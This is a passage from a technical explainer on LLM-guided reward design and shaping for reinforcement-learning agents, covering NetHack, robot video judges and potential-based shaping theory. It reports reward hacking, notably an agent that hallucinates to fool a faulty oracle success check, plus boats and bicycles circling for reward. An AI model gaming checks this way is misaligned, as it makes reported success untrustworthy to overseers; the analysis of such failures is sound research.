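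The agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kill it and eat the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as other characters. The agent would then find another monster and, instead of attacking as it normally would, stay peaceful even if the monster attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster's appearance would keep changing until it looked like the oracle. The success check tested only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it recorded the task as complete.

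Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can produce misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises them together. Agents trained only on the LLM's reward played fairly sensibly, and agents trained only on the task reward did not discover the trick.

The second half of that argument is weaker than it looks. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no real progress, so they may have behaved acceptably only because they weren't skilled enough to cheat. The flaw was in a success check that people had written, and it was there all along. The LLM's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and those extra skills let it exploit the flaw, as Krakovna and colleagues would predict. Effective guidance from a language model can therefore make a flawed reward more dangerous.

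The researchers also tried rewording the LLM's prompt without changing its meaning much. Among other small edits, they replaced "descriptions" with "messages" and asked the LLM to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained with the new prompt went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle, a change that would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts. In another experiment, the researchers corrected the check so that it ignored successes during hallucination. Agents trained with the original prompt could still find the oracle, but less often, so the 30 per cent figure overstates how well they did the intended task.

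### Labelling events as the agent explores

In Motif, the LLM judges messages from past games before the agent starts training. If the agent gets further than the agents that played those games, it will see messages that the LLM never judged, and the reward model will have to extrapolate. The method also needs the past games to be varied. In this case they came from agents that already had a usable reward, even though the method is supposed to provide one.

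*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) presents ONI, a system that removes this stage. An LLM on a separate machine labels new messages as helpful or unhelpful for making progress, without interrupting the agent's play. It labels the most recent message first, so the labels tend to keep up with the agent as it reaches new areas.

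Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of using the LLM's answers. The simplest looks up each message in a table and gives no reward if the message has no label yet. Another trains a small network on the labels, so a message can earn a reward if it resembles one the LLM called helpful. The third has the LLM compare messages and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results, as Motif does. The small network did slightly but consistently better than the table, and comparisons brought no clear benefit beyond that. With the small network, agents matched Motif on every task except the oracle, without Motif's extra billion steps of data collection.

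The labelling needed only modest computing power. A small Llama model on one graphics processor labelled around 810,000 messages during a training run of two billion steps, about one for every 2,500 steps. The run took about 20 hours, with the game running at 80 to 95 per cent of its normal speed. When the researchers threw away 99 per cent of the labels, the table performed much worse but the network still performed well, which suggests that most of the labels were redundant.

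Online labelling matters most when the agent reaches situations the LLM has not yet labelled, but these experiments hardly test that case. All the tasks take place early in NetHack, where the agent sees only a small fraction of the game's messages. ONI also labels each message only once, so a label stays even if it was wrong, or if something that helps a beginner wastes an expert's time.

A baseline that used no LLM came close to ONI on the main tasks, which raises another doubt about how much the LLM contributed. The baseline used stored word vectors to reward messages according to how closely their words matched a written goal. The two methods differed when the researchers asked for gold without combat, and then for combat without gold. ONI's agents followed each instruction, while the word-matching agents behaved almost identically under both, presumably because both instructions mention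 gold and combat.

### Plain-language constraints and credit for single steps

The same approach can judge whole attempts instead of single events. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM4PG, which writes a short summary of each of two attempts and asks an LLM which is better. It then fits a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing r(A) and r(B) with each attempt's total reward.

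In one small grid world, the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. With the learned reward, it converged after about 50,000 steps, less than half as many as with the original reward. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the agent should drop the key exactly three times before opening the door. The agent learned to do so, and did slightly better than with a standard method that penalises violations with a formula. But the reward model received only three facts about each attempt: whether it succeeded, how long it took and how often the agent dropped the key. Someone had already chosen to count key drops, and could have written the rule directly.

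Judging whole attempts leaves the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out which steps deserve the credit for a result. An agent that learns only its total at the end of an episode can't easily tell a good move from a bad one. Qu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Latent Reward* (AAAI 2025), address this with a mixture of code and learning. GPT-4o writes a function that measures several aspects of each step, and a small network f learns to combine these measurements into a reward. Training minimises

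(R − Σₜ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))²

where R is the episode's total and φ is the LLM's function. For a humanoid learning to stand up, the measurements included torso height and stability. They reduced a state of 376 numbers to about six.

On some tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents that received the simulator's true reward at every step. The LLM has less control here than in Motif, because it chooses what to measure while the environment still supplies the total that the step rewards should add up to. The network can learn to give a useless measurement little weight, but it can't recover something important that the LLM left out.

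### Judging robots from video

Physical robots' observations have no captions, so recent systems use vision-language models to judge images or video against a written instruction. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of these systems. RL-VLM-F works much like Motif but compares images. TOPReward prompts a model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the word "true" as the score, which gives a graded reward without extra training. VLAC compares the scene before and after an action to estimate whether the task moved forwards or backwards. Robo-Dopamine also estimates changes in progress, using a picture of the goal as well as an instruction.

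*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 22 models judge robot behaviour. The models watched 2,831 videos of real robots and rated each result from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for perfect completion. Their ratings were compared with correct ratings that people had checked. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, by 0.91. The error varied widely between settings. GPT-5's was 0.28 on one collection of videos and 1.37 on another. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well be better.

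The best judge was a much smaller model, RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for the job. Its average error was 0.67. Most robot videos show successes, so they provide few examples of failure for training. The researchers created more by pairing videos of successes with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short so that the task was only partly done. When they left out these artificial failures, the error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

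They then used the judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The two models' average errors differ by only a quarter of a point, yet the robot learned to move the monkey from one model's scores, while the other's barely helped. Twenty trials on two tasks can't establish how closely a judge's accuracy is related to the trained agent's performance, but the same researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between the two in simulation. The person still did best, despite giving only a yes or no while the models used a five-point scale.

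An agent that learns by exploring will fail in ways that no training video contains. To prepare their judge for this, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures. For successful recordings, the model learns to estimate progress at each frame, on the assumption that an expert halfway through the video is halfway through the task. That assumption fails for an unsuccessful attempt, in which the robot may advance, drop the object and start again. So the model also learns to judge which of two videos shows the task done better, which doesn't require a separate score for the failed attempt. Some of the training videos run partly backwards to teach the model what undoing progress looks like.

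Robometer was 32 per cent better than the best earlier models at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Liang and colleagues also report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative when they used it to train robots in several ways, including reinforcement learning. Comparison is useful for robots for much the same reason as in NetHack, namely that it is easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one.

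### How judges compare with reward code

An LLM judge can apply norms that nobody thought to write down. NetHack players start with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the game's score killed their pet in 99.4 per cent of games, according to Klissarov and colleagues, while agents trained on the LLM's reward did so in 33.4 per cent, with wide variation between runs. The prompt did not mention pets. A programmer could have added a penalty, but only after thinking of the problem. A prompt that encouraged combat easily overrode the norm, and the reward model began to favour attacking the pet dog.

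A judge also needs less access to the environment than reward code does. Zhang and colleagues point out that the variables reward code reads are often noisy or missing outside a simulator or a specially equipped laboratory. A video judge needs only a camera and an instruction.

In exchange, the reward becomes noisier. Motif's LLM tended to rank longer messages higher, regardless of their content. Removing the noise can also remove information. Messages about kicking the kitten were among the lowest-ranked, but the researchers set every reward below the median to zero, so the agent received the same reward for hurting the kitten as for any other event in the bottom half of the ranking.

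Mistakes are also harder to find in a reward model than in code such as Eureka's, where a reader can spot the line with the faulty spin penalty. Klissarov and colleagues had no such line to inspect, and discovered the preference for long messages by listing the messages with the highest rewards. Judges also need more computation, since a model such as RoboReward has to process a video after every attempt. The procedure that produced its training labels was slower still, because it used several models to describe the video, propose instructions and check the results. The researchers therefore ran it once and trained a single model on its output.

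Finally, a judge can score only what its captions or images show. Motif's reward model received the on-screen message but not the rest of the screen. A single photograph of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the robot is opening or closing it. A longer video can, but the full recording is available only after the attempt, too late to guide the robot during it. Comparing the scene before and after each action gives faster feedback, though small errors can add up over a long task. An agent may also learn to exploit whatever the camera misses.

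## Which added rewards change what the agent ends up doing

LLM-written reward code and LLM judges both make mistakes. How long a mistake affects the agent depends partly on how the LLM's reward is used in training. Eureka's code replaces the task's own reward. In other systems, such as the strongest version of Motif, the agent trains on the task's reward plus an extra reward from the LLM. Some extra rewards change which behaviour is best, while others can change only how quickly the agent finds the best behaviour.

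Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to tell which added rewards change what an agent ends up doing. Their work could explain a failure that Klassen (2016) recounts in lecture slides on the paper. Researchers had rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but had not penalised it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

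### A loop that pays

A task with three states shows the problem. From A, the agent can only go to B. From B, it can return to A or go to the goal, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. No other move earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight to the goal from A has a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and moving between A and B forever has a return of 0.

Suppose an LLM correctly identifies B as being on the way to the goal and adds a bonus of 1 for each arrival there. The route to the goal is now worth 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. But an agent that loops collects the bonus on every second step, so its return is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. The best policy is now to keep looping and never reach the goal.

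The remedy is to charge the agent for leaving B. Ng, Harada and Russell give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 1 at B and 0 at A and the goal, the agent now earns 0.9 for arriving at B and receives a penalty of 1 for leaving it. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the reward, and the agent gains nothing from the loop.

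| Reward | Loop forever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 2.7 |
| Task reward plus 1 for each arrival at B | 5.26 | 3.7 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0 | 2.7 |

### Why the potentials cancel

The same cancellation happens in any task. Here are the extra rewards from an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each with its discount applied:

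```
step 1:   γΦ(s₁)  −  Φ(s₀)
step 2:   γ²Φ(s₂) −  γΦ(s₁)
step 3:   γ³Φ(s₃) −  γ²Φ(s₂)
...
step N:   γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)
```

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next line. Only two terms survive, so if G is the return from the task's own reward, the shaped return is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

If the last state has a potential of zero, this becomes G′ = G − Φ(s₀). In an episode that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀) because it has not yet acted, so shaping changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Klassen notes that a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal for the original task.

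The γ in the formula has to be the agent's own discount factor. If the extra reward were simply Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent would gain 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 from each trip from A to B and back, which would give it a small incentive to loop. If the agent does not discount, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

The final potential is easier to get wrong. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One is worth 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.9, the shaped reward is 109 for the good ending and 900 for the worthless one. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops removes the problem, and the paper shows that this must include episodes that run out of time. An LLM asked to rate progress will naturally give a finished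 task its highest rating, so the programmer has to replace that rating with zero.

### Which mistakes last

A potential can be completely wrong without changing the best policy. Suppose the LLM gets the example backwards and gives A a potential of 1 and B a potential of 0. The agent now loses 1 on its first correct move. The route to the goal is worth 1.7 and looping is worth −1, but the difference is still 2.7. With enough exploration, the agent can learn that the hint was wrong.

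If the LLM had instead added a plain bonus of 1 for every arrival at A, looping would be worth 4.74 and reaching the goal 2.7. More training would only make the agent better at looping, because the LLM's mistake would be part of the reward it is trained to maximize.

Most LLM-written rewards are of this second kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards carry no guarantee, because they lack the discount correction and include terms such as penalties for stagnation. Bonuses given at every step can encourage the agent to delay finishing. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but it can still change which route is best.

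Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the agent's best policy worse at the original task unless more is known about the environment. This doesn't mean that every useful shaping reward must come from a potential, though *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says people sometimes read it that way. In the example, a plain bonus of 0.5 at B is harmless, because looping is then worth 2.63 and the goal route 3.2. If the goal were worth 2 instead of 3, the goal route would be worth 2.3 and the same bonus would make looping the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that are safe in a given task. An LLM that writes a bonus without knowing the task's numbers can't be sure the bonus is in that set.

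Existing bonuses can sometimes be converted into potential-based rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that does this for curiosity or novelty bonuses, using the total bonus the agent expects to collect in future as the potential. In small grid worlds, agents with the unconverted bonus settled on worse policies than agents with the converted one.

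### Shaping as a first guess

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep a table or network of *Q-values*. A Q-value estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the Q-values before training starts.

The proof compares two learners. One starts with ordinary Q-values and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the task's reward r, but Φ(s) is already included in its starting values. After each step, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

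r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best action in the next state. The second learner's error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression in a different order, so the two learners make identical corrections at every step. Their estimates differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing these estimates, including the usual exploration rules, therefore works the same way for both learners.

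In the A–B example, Φ(B) = 1 acts as a first guess that B is worth 1. B's true value is 3, and the estimate moves towards 3 once the agent has reached the goal. An agent can outgrow a potential in the sense that experience gradually replaces this first guess.

### Putting an LLM's advice into a potential

Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked LLMs for a plan and gave higher potential to the states or moves that appeared in it. When they prompted four models directly for move-by-move plans on three small grid tasks, only two of the twelve pairings of model and task produced a working plan. The LLMs produced more complete plans with a *verifier*, a program that rejected impossible moves and asked the model again, but only GPT-3.5 succeeded at fetching a key, opening a door and reaching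 the goal.

Plans made of larger steps, such as "pick up the key", were more useful. The potential was the number of steps completed so far, and even a plan that covered only one of four or five steps made learning faster. Incomplete plans for individual moves did not help. (The formula that Bhambri and colleagues give for these larger steps leaves out γ, so the theorem covers it exactly only when the agent does not discount.)

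The same potential can serve many tasks because it does not define the task. In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an LLM written descriptions of an agent exploring without a goal. The LLM then supplied general knowledge about the environment as code, as preferences between short stretches of play, or as suggested goals. The researchers turned each form into a potential and reused it. In large grid worlds, all three forms generally made learning faster than standard novelty bonuses did, even when the target was a kind of object that had never been a target in the original data. The novelty methods could hardly solve the tasks that required visiting two objects in order.

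Rewards written as code depended most on the quality of the LLM. A small Llama 2 model could not write a valid program, but its preferences and suggested goals worked only slightly worse than those of GPT models.

### The same scores used in two ways

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) is the clearest test of the theorem's practical value. Müller and Kudenko had small vision-language models compare pairs of images from simulated robot tasks, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, much as Motif does with messages, and used the resulting scores as a potential. They compared this method with RL-VLM-F, which added its scores directly to the task's reward.

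The labels were poor. Their accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 per cent across seven tasks, while always choosing the image in the same position would give about 50 per cent. On the four tasks labelled by one of the models, that model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time.

On all five tasks where the labels were more accurate than chance, the potential made learning faster than the success-only reward did. Direct scores helped about as much on two of these tasks but interfered with learning on the other three, including one where 70 per cent of the labels were correct. When the labels were no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly, but direct scores could leave the agent worse off than it would have been with no guidance.

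Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. When every label was wrong, the agents began more slowly than those with no shaping, as expected, since the shaping rewarded them for staying away from the door. They still learned to open it, and eventually did better than the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may make exploration more efficient. Shaping clearly sped up learning only when the labels were at least about 60 per cent accurate.

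This design follows the theorem closely. The potential is zero in terminal states and stays below 0.9, less than the reward of 1 for success, so the agent still gains by finishing. The system also retrains the potential as the agent reaches new states, which is allowed because the guarantee covers potentials that change over time.

Other recent systems deliberately give up part of the guarantee. According to *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), practical methods often relax it because exact potentials are hard to obtain in complex environments and dense feedback makes learning easier.

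In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven pretrained models judge progress in text-based household tasks and science experiments. The models correctly identified which of two partly finished attempts had got further 92.5 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 74.7 per cent when they had to place an attempt on a list of milestones, though guessing would have given 20 per cent or less. The milestones came from the task description and one successful expert attempt. In every configuration tested, agents trained on the resulting potentials succeeded more often than agents trained on the final outcome alone.

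That system multiplies later rewards by γρ at each step instead of γ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is below 1, later rewards count for less, the potentials no longer cancel, and an agent gains by making progress early. With ρ at 0.5, the loop in the A–B example would be worth about 0.56 instead of 0, compared with 1.8 for the goal route. The potential of the final state also stays in the sum, so a failed attempt earns credit for how far it got. These changes may well help the agent learn, but they also let the judge's errors affect which policy is best.

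### Writing advice straight into the Q-values

Wiewiora's result suggests skipping the shaping reward and changing the value estimates directly. Wu (2024), in *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, had GPT-4o list actions that would help or hinder in particular states and give each a Q-value. For example, moving backwards would get a low value for a robot arm facing a drawer. After 5,000 steps of ordinary exploration, training pulled the agent's value estimates towards the LLM's numbers and its policy towards the recommended actions and away from the discouraged ones. The LLM then had no further role. After another 10,000 steps, the system discarded the weaker half of its 20 agents and continued training the rest.

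Across 20 tasks, this improved learning efficiency by an average of 16.87 per cent over the best standard algorithm for each task. On four robot-arm tasks, Wu reports peak performance 253.8 per cent higher than the better of Eureka and Text2Reward. That comparison favours the method, because Eureka ran for only one of its usual five rounds and so could not revise its rewards. More convincingly, the underlying algorithm failed to learn three of these four tasks in a million steps without the LLM's values, but learned all four with them, even when the system kept its weaker agents.

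Unlike a potential, these values can favour one action over another in the same state. Wu argues that ordinary learning will correct any mistakes, but the proof concerns the best values for the data the agent has collected. An agent steered away from the right action may never collect the data that would show the advice was wrong.

### When the guarantee is little help

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how long an algorithm will take to find it. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. A bad potential can cause this by making every promising state look worthless.

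Reward shaping can fail even with a perfect potential if the agent's initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the true value of every square as its potential, so that every correct move earned exactly 0 and every mistake earned less. When all the Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent still had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With a starting value of 1, each action looked worse than the untried ones once the agent had tried it, so the agent had to work through all the alternatives. With −1, it could settle on a poor action merely because it had tried that one early. A starting value of 0.01 worked well.

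Adding a suitable constant to the potential can correct such a mismatch, but it doesn't always work. In one version of the grid task, the agent lost 1 point per step, and the correction made the potentials large and negative. Because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, ending an episode then brought a large reward. In some runs the agent kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time, and it never learned the task within the training budget, though it would have recovered with unlimited training.

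Fine-grained progress scores can also penalize small improvements. With γ at 0.9, a step that raises the potential from 0.50 to 0.55 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.50 = −0.005.

A more basic limit is that shaping preserves the task's reward even when that reward is wrong. Müller and Kudenko describe their method as inherently resilient to reward hacking, but that resilience covers only the reward the LLM adds. If CoastRunners' score is the task reward, no choice of potential makes circling in the lagoon less attractive, and a good hint about steering might help the boat reach the lagoon sooner. With shaping, Motif's agents would still have had a reason to fool the faulty check for the oracle.

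When an LLM's advice is used only as a potential, it stops influencing the agent once training is complete, whether the advice was good or bad. If Motif had used the LLM's preference for sparing pets this way, a fully trained agent would have had no reason to spare them. A designer who wants the LLM's norms to last has to put them in the reward itself, where any mistakes in them will also last.

Many of the tasks people use an LLM for have no reliable task reward. If the task reward is zero everywhere, potential-based shaping gives every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), so no policy is better than another. When a video judge is a robot's only measure of success, its scores therefore can't be used only as a potential.

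## Language models as the agent's starting policy

An LLM can also suggest actions to an agent that trains on the task's own reward. How long the suggestions influence the agent depends on whether training only starts from them or keeps pulling the agent back towards them.

### Starting from the LLM's behaviour

The simplest approach is to let the LLM play and train the agent on the recordings. In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025) had a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play ten episodes of simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained a separate network on those episodes and then let it keep learning by trial and error. This network needed two to ten times less data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

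The LLM often played poorly, but the method assumes only that its episodes include the states a good policy would visit and the actions it would take. Episodes of random play were much less useful. A larger LLM brought no clear advantage.

Copying actions can backfire if the LLM's policy has gaps. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a policy as a short program for a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. They then damaged the program by replacing one or two of its skills with random moves. Agents trained on its successful episodes mostly began well, but their returns fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and one million steps. New learning had overwritten the copied behaviour before the agents could make up for the damaged skill. After two million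 steps, agents with one damaged skill had recovered only to a return of 0.4 to 0.7.

The alternative was to copy values instead of actions. Kadkol and Wong estimated how much return the program's behaviour would earn from each situation, and gave every action in that situation the same starting value. The agent begins with information about which situations are promising but has no preference between actions. By Wiewiora's result, these starting values give the same kind of head start as a potential. Most agents with one damaged skill reached a return of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps, and none collapsed.

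### Pulling the agent towards a prior

An LLM that serves only as the starting policy stops influencing the agent once training moves away from that policy. To make the influence last, designers can add a penalty for departing from the LLM's suggestions. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the general form of this penalty, which needs a reference policy and a number that sets the penalty's strength.

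Let p(a|s) be the probability that the LLM gives to action a in state s. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(a|s) to maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α · KL(π ‖ p)

The first term is the expected value of the agent's choice. The second is the penalty, and α is its weight. The KL divergence measures how far π is from p:

KL(π ‖ p) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / p(a|s)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define a new distribution

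π*(a|s) = p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives Q(s,a) = α log [π*(a|s) / p(a|s)] + α log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms in p cancel and leave

α log Z − α · KL(π ‖ π*)

The agent can't affect the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*. The solution is therefore

π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α)

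The agent multiplies the LLM's probability for each action by exp(value/α), a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose the LLM gives probability 0.99 to an action worth 1 and probability 0.01 to an action worth 2. The odds of choosing the better action are then (0.01/0.99) × exp(1/α).

| α | Chance of choosing the better action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.22 | about 50% |
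| 0.1 | 99.6% |

At α = 1, the agent has the correct values but still nearly always takes the worse action. Unless the designers reduce α during training, a bad prior changes the policy that training aims for, whereas a bad hint in potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The right α also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α.

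The table describes an agent whose value estimates for both actions are already accurate. At the start of training the two estimates may be equal, and the agent then follows the prior and tries the better action about once in a hundred visits.

If the LLM gives the better action a probability of exactly zero, no positive α helps, because zero times any finite number is zero.

### LINVIT: how much data a good prior saves

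Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, built this penalty into a learning algorithm, LINVIT, and analysed how much data it needs. Before each episode, the algorithm does three things:

1. It counts where each action has led so far. From these counts it estimates how the environment works and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic value for every action. Both calculations include a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the LLM's policy, so λ does the job of α.
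3. It sets the policy for the next episode. The agent mostly follows the best policy under the optimistic values and the penalty. With probability 1/H at each step, where H is the length of an episode, it takes the action with the widest gap between the two values, which is the one it has most to learn about.

The analysis depends on D, the KL divergence of the best policy from the LLM's policy, summed over an episode. To get within ε of the best possible return, Zhang and colleagues set λ = ε/(2D). The pull towards the LLM then lowers the agent's return by at most λD, or ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for errors in learning. They conclude that the number of episodes needed is proportional to D. The formula in their theorem omits D, but the last step of the proof gives a number proportional to D/ε².

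The closer the LLM is to the best policy, therefore, the stronger the pull can be and the less data the algorithm needs. Even with a poor LLM, the algorithm can get as close to the best return as the designers like, given a weaker pull and more data. In the two-action example, the best policy always takes the better action, so D is log 100, or about 4.6. If the LLM gave that action one chance in a million, D would be 13.8, and the bound would require only three times as many episodes. If the LLM gave it no chance at all, D would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

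The bound is far too loose to predict how much training an agent really needs. It grows with the fourth power of the number of actions and the sixth power of the episode's length, so with ten actions and ten-step episodes, these two terms alone contribute a factor of ten billion.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simplified version called SLINVIT. The LLM proposes several next actions, and copies of the agent try each of them for a step or two. The system then carries out the sequence with the best combination of estimated value and LLM probability. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the estimated value was the share of the task's preconditions that the agent had met, calculated by code that an LLM wrote and a person checked. SLINVIT completed 97 per cent of 134 tasks with GPT-3, compared with 92.5 per cent for the best earlier method. In one task the LLM suggested picking up a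 towel instead of a cloth, and the search corrected the mistake.

These are good results for search, but they hardly test the theorem, because it is about improving a policy over many episodes and none of the agents did that.

### Choosing from a few proposals

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, approximated the formula without calculating any prior probabilities. In each state, an LLM writes k suggestions, usually five, and a simple rule matches each one to a legal action. A network estimates the Q-value of each suggestion, and the agent picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The prior affects the choice because the LLM suggests actions with a higher prior probability more often. Yan and colleagues proved that the resulting policy converges to the one given by the formula as k goes to infinity.

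With five proposals, the approximation can be far from the formula. In the two-action example, the better action appears among five proposals only 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent, of the time. The agent can't choose it more often than that however small α is, whereas the formula gives 99.6 per cent at α = 0.1. It would take 69 proposals to give the better action an even chance of appearing. An agent trained this way can learn to reject the LLM's first choice, but only in favour of another action the LLM has proposed.

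The researchers used the proposals in two value-based methods. DQN-Prior learns by trial and error, and CQL-Prior learns from a fixed set of recordings. Both consider only the actions the LLM proposes, both when choosing an action and when estimating the next state's value. In ALFWorld, where the agent has up to 50 legal actions, the ordinary algorithm struggled to start learning, while DQN-Prior learned by choosing from a shortlist of five. It also succeeded at a cooking game and a small grid world that the LLM could not solve alone.

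CQL-Prior learned to prepare and deliver a salad from about 1,200 recorded steps, while ordinary CQL failed with about 12,000. From this comparison, the researchers claim that CQL-Prior needs over 90 per cent less data. With about 24,000 steps, however, ordinary CQL scored 1.33, higher than the 1.19 CQL-Prior reached with its largest dataset of about 3,900. The researchers did not report CQL-Prior's score on the larger datasets, so it isn't clear which method does better when data is plentiful.

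They also varied the number of proposals after training the network on five. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld tasks that involve putting one object somewhere. With one proposal, the network has nothing to choose between, so the first column shows the LLM acting alone.

| Method and tasks | 1 proposal | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-Prior, training tasks | 19% | 62% | 77% | 65% |
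| DQN-Prior, new tasks | 4% | 38% | 42% | 42% |
| CQL-Prior, training tasks | 19% | 80% | 81% | 77% |
| CQL-Prior, new tasks | 4% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

A longer list is more likely to include the best action, but it also brings in actions that the network never saw in training. The network's estimates for those actions may be badly wrong, which probably explains why 15 proposals did worse than 10 on the training tasks.

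The policy-based method, GFlan-Prior, trains a small language model as the agent and penalizes its KL divergence from a larger LLM's proposals. It did much better than the same training without the penalty, and about as well as DQN-Prior. Estimating the penalty from five proposals worked better than estimating it from one. A large α kept the agent close to the LLM's suggestions, while a small α let it explore. GFlan-Prior was more sensitive to α than DQN-Prior.

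In ALFWorld, α was just 0.01 and finishing the task earned a reward of 1. With α this small, a difference of 0.05 in estimated value between two actions multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-valued one by about 150. So in DQN-Prior, the LLM mainly determined which actions were candidates, and the choice among them depended mostly on the Q-values.

How researchers extract a prior from an LLM also affects performance. Qwen-1.5 7B completed 19 per cent of the tasks when Yan and colleagues let it write freely and matched its answer to a legal action, but none when they instead calculated how likely it was to write each legal action.

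### Correcting an agent that is stuck

An LLM can advise the agent at selected steps only. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Yan and Yang (2025) start with a trained agent that has stopped improving. Their system, ULTRA, turns the agent's past episodes into text and prompts GPT-4o to identify the moments that most influenced later rewards and the action the agent should have taken at each. ULTRA stores these actions in a lookup table. During further training, the agent takes the table's action in the listed states and follows its own policy in all others. They call this *policy modulation*. In a second version, the LLM rewards or penalises the agent's actions at the same moments.

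| Task | Before | LLM actions | LLM rewards | Both |
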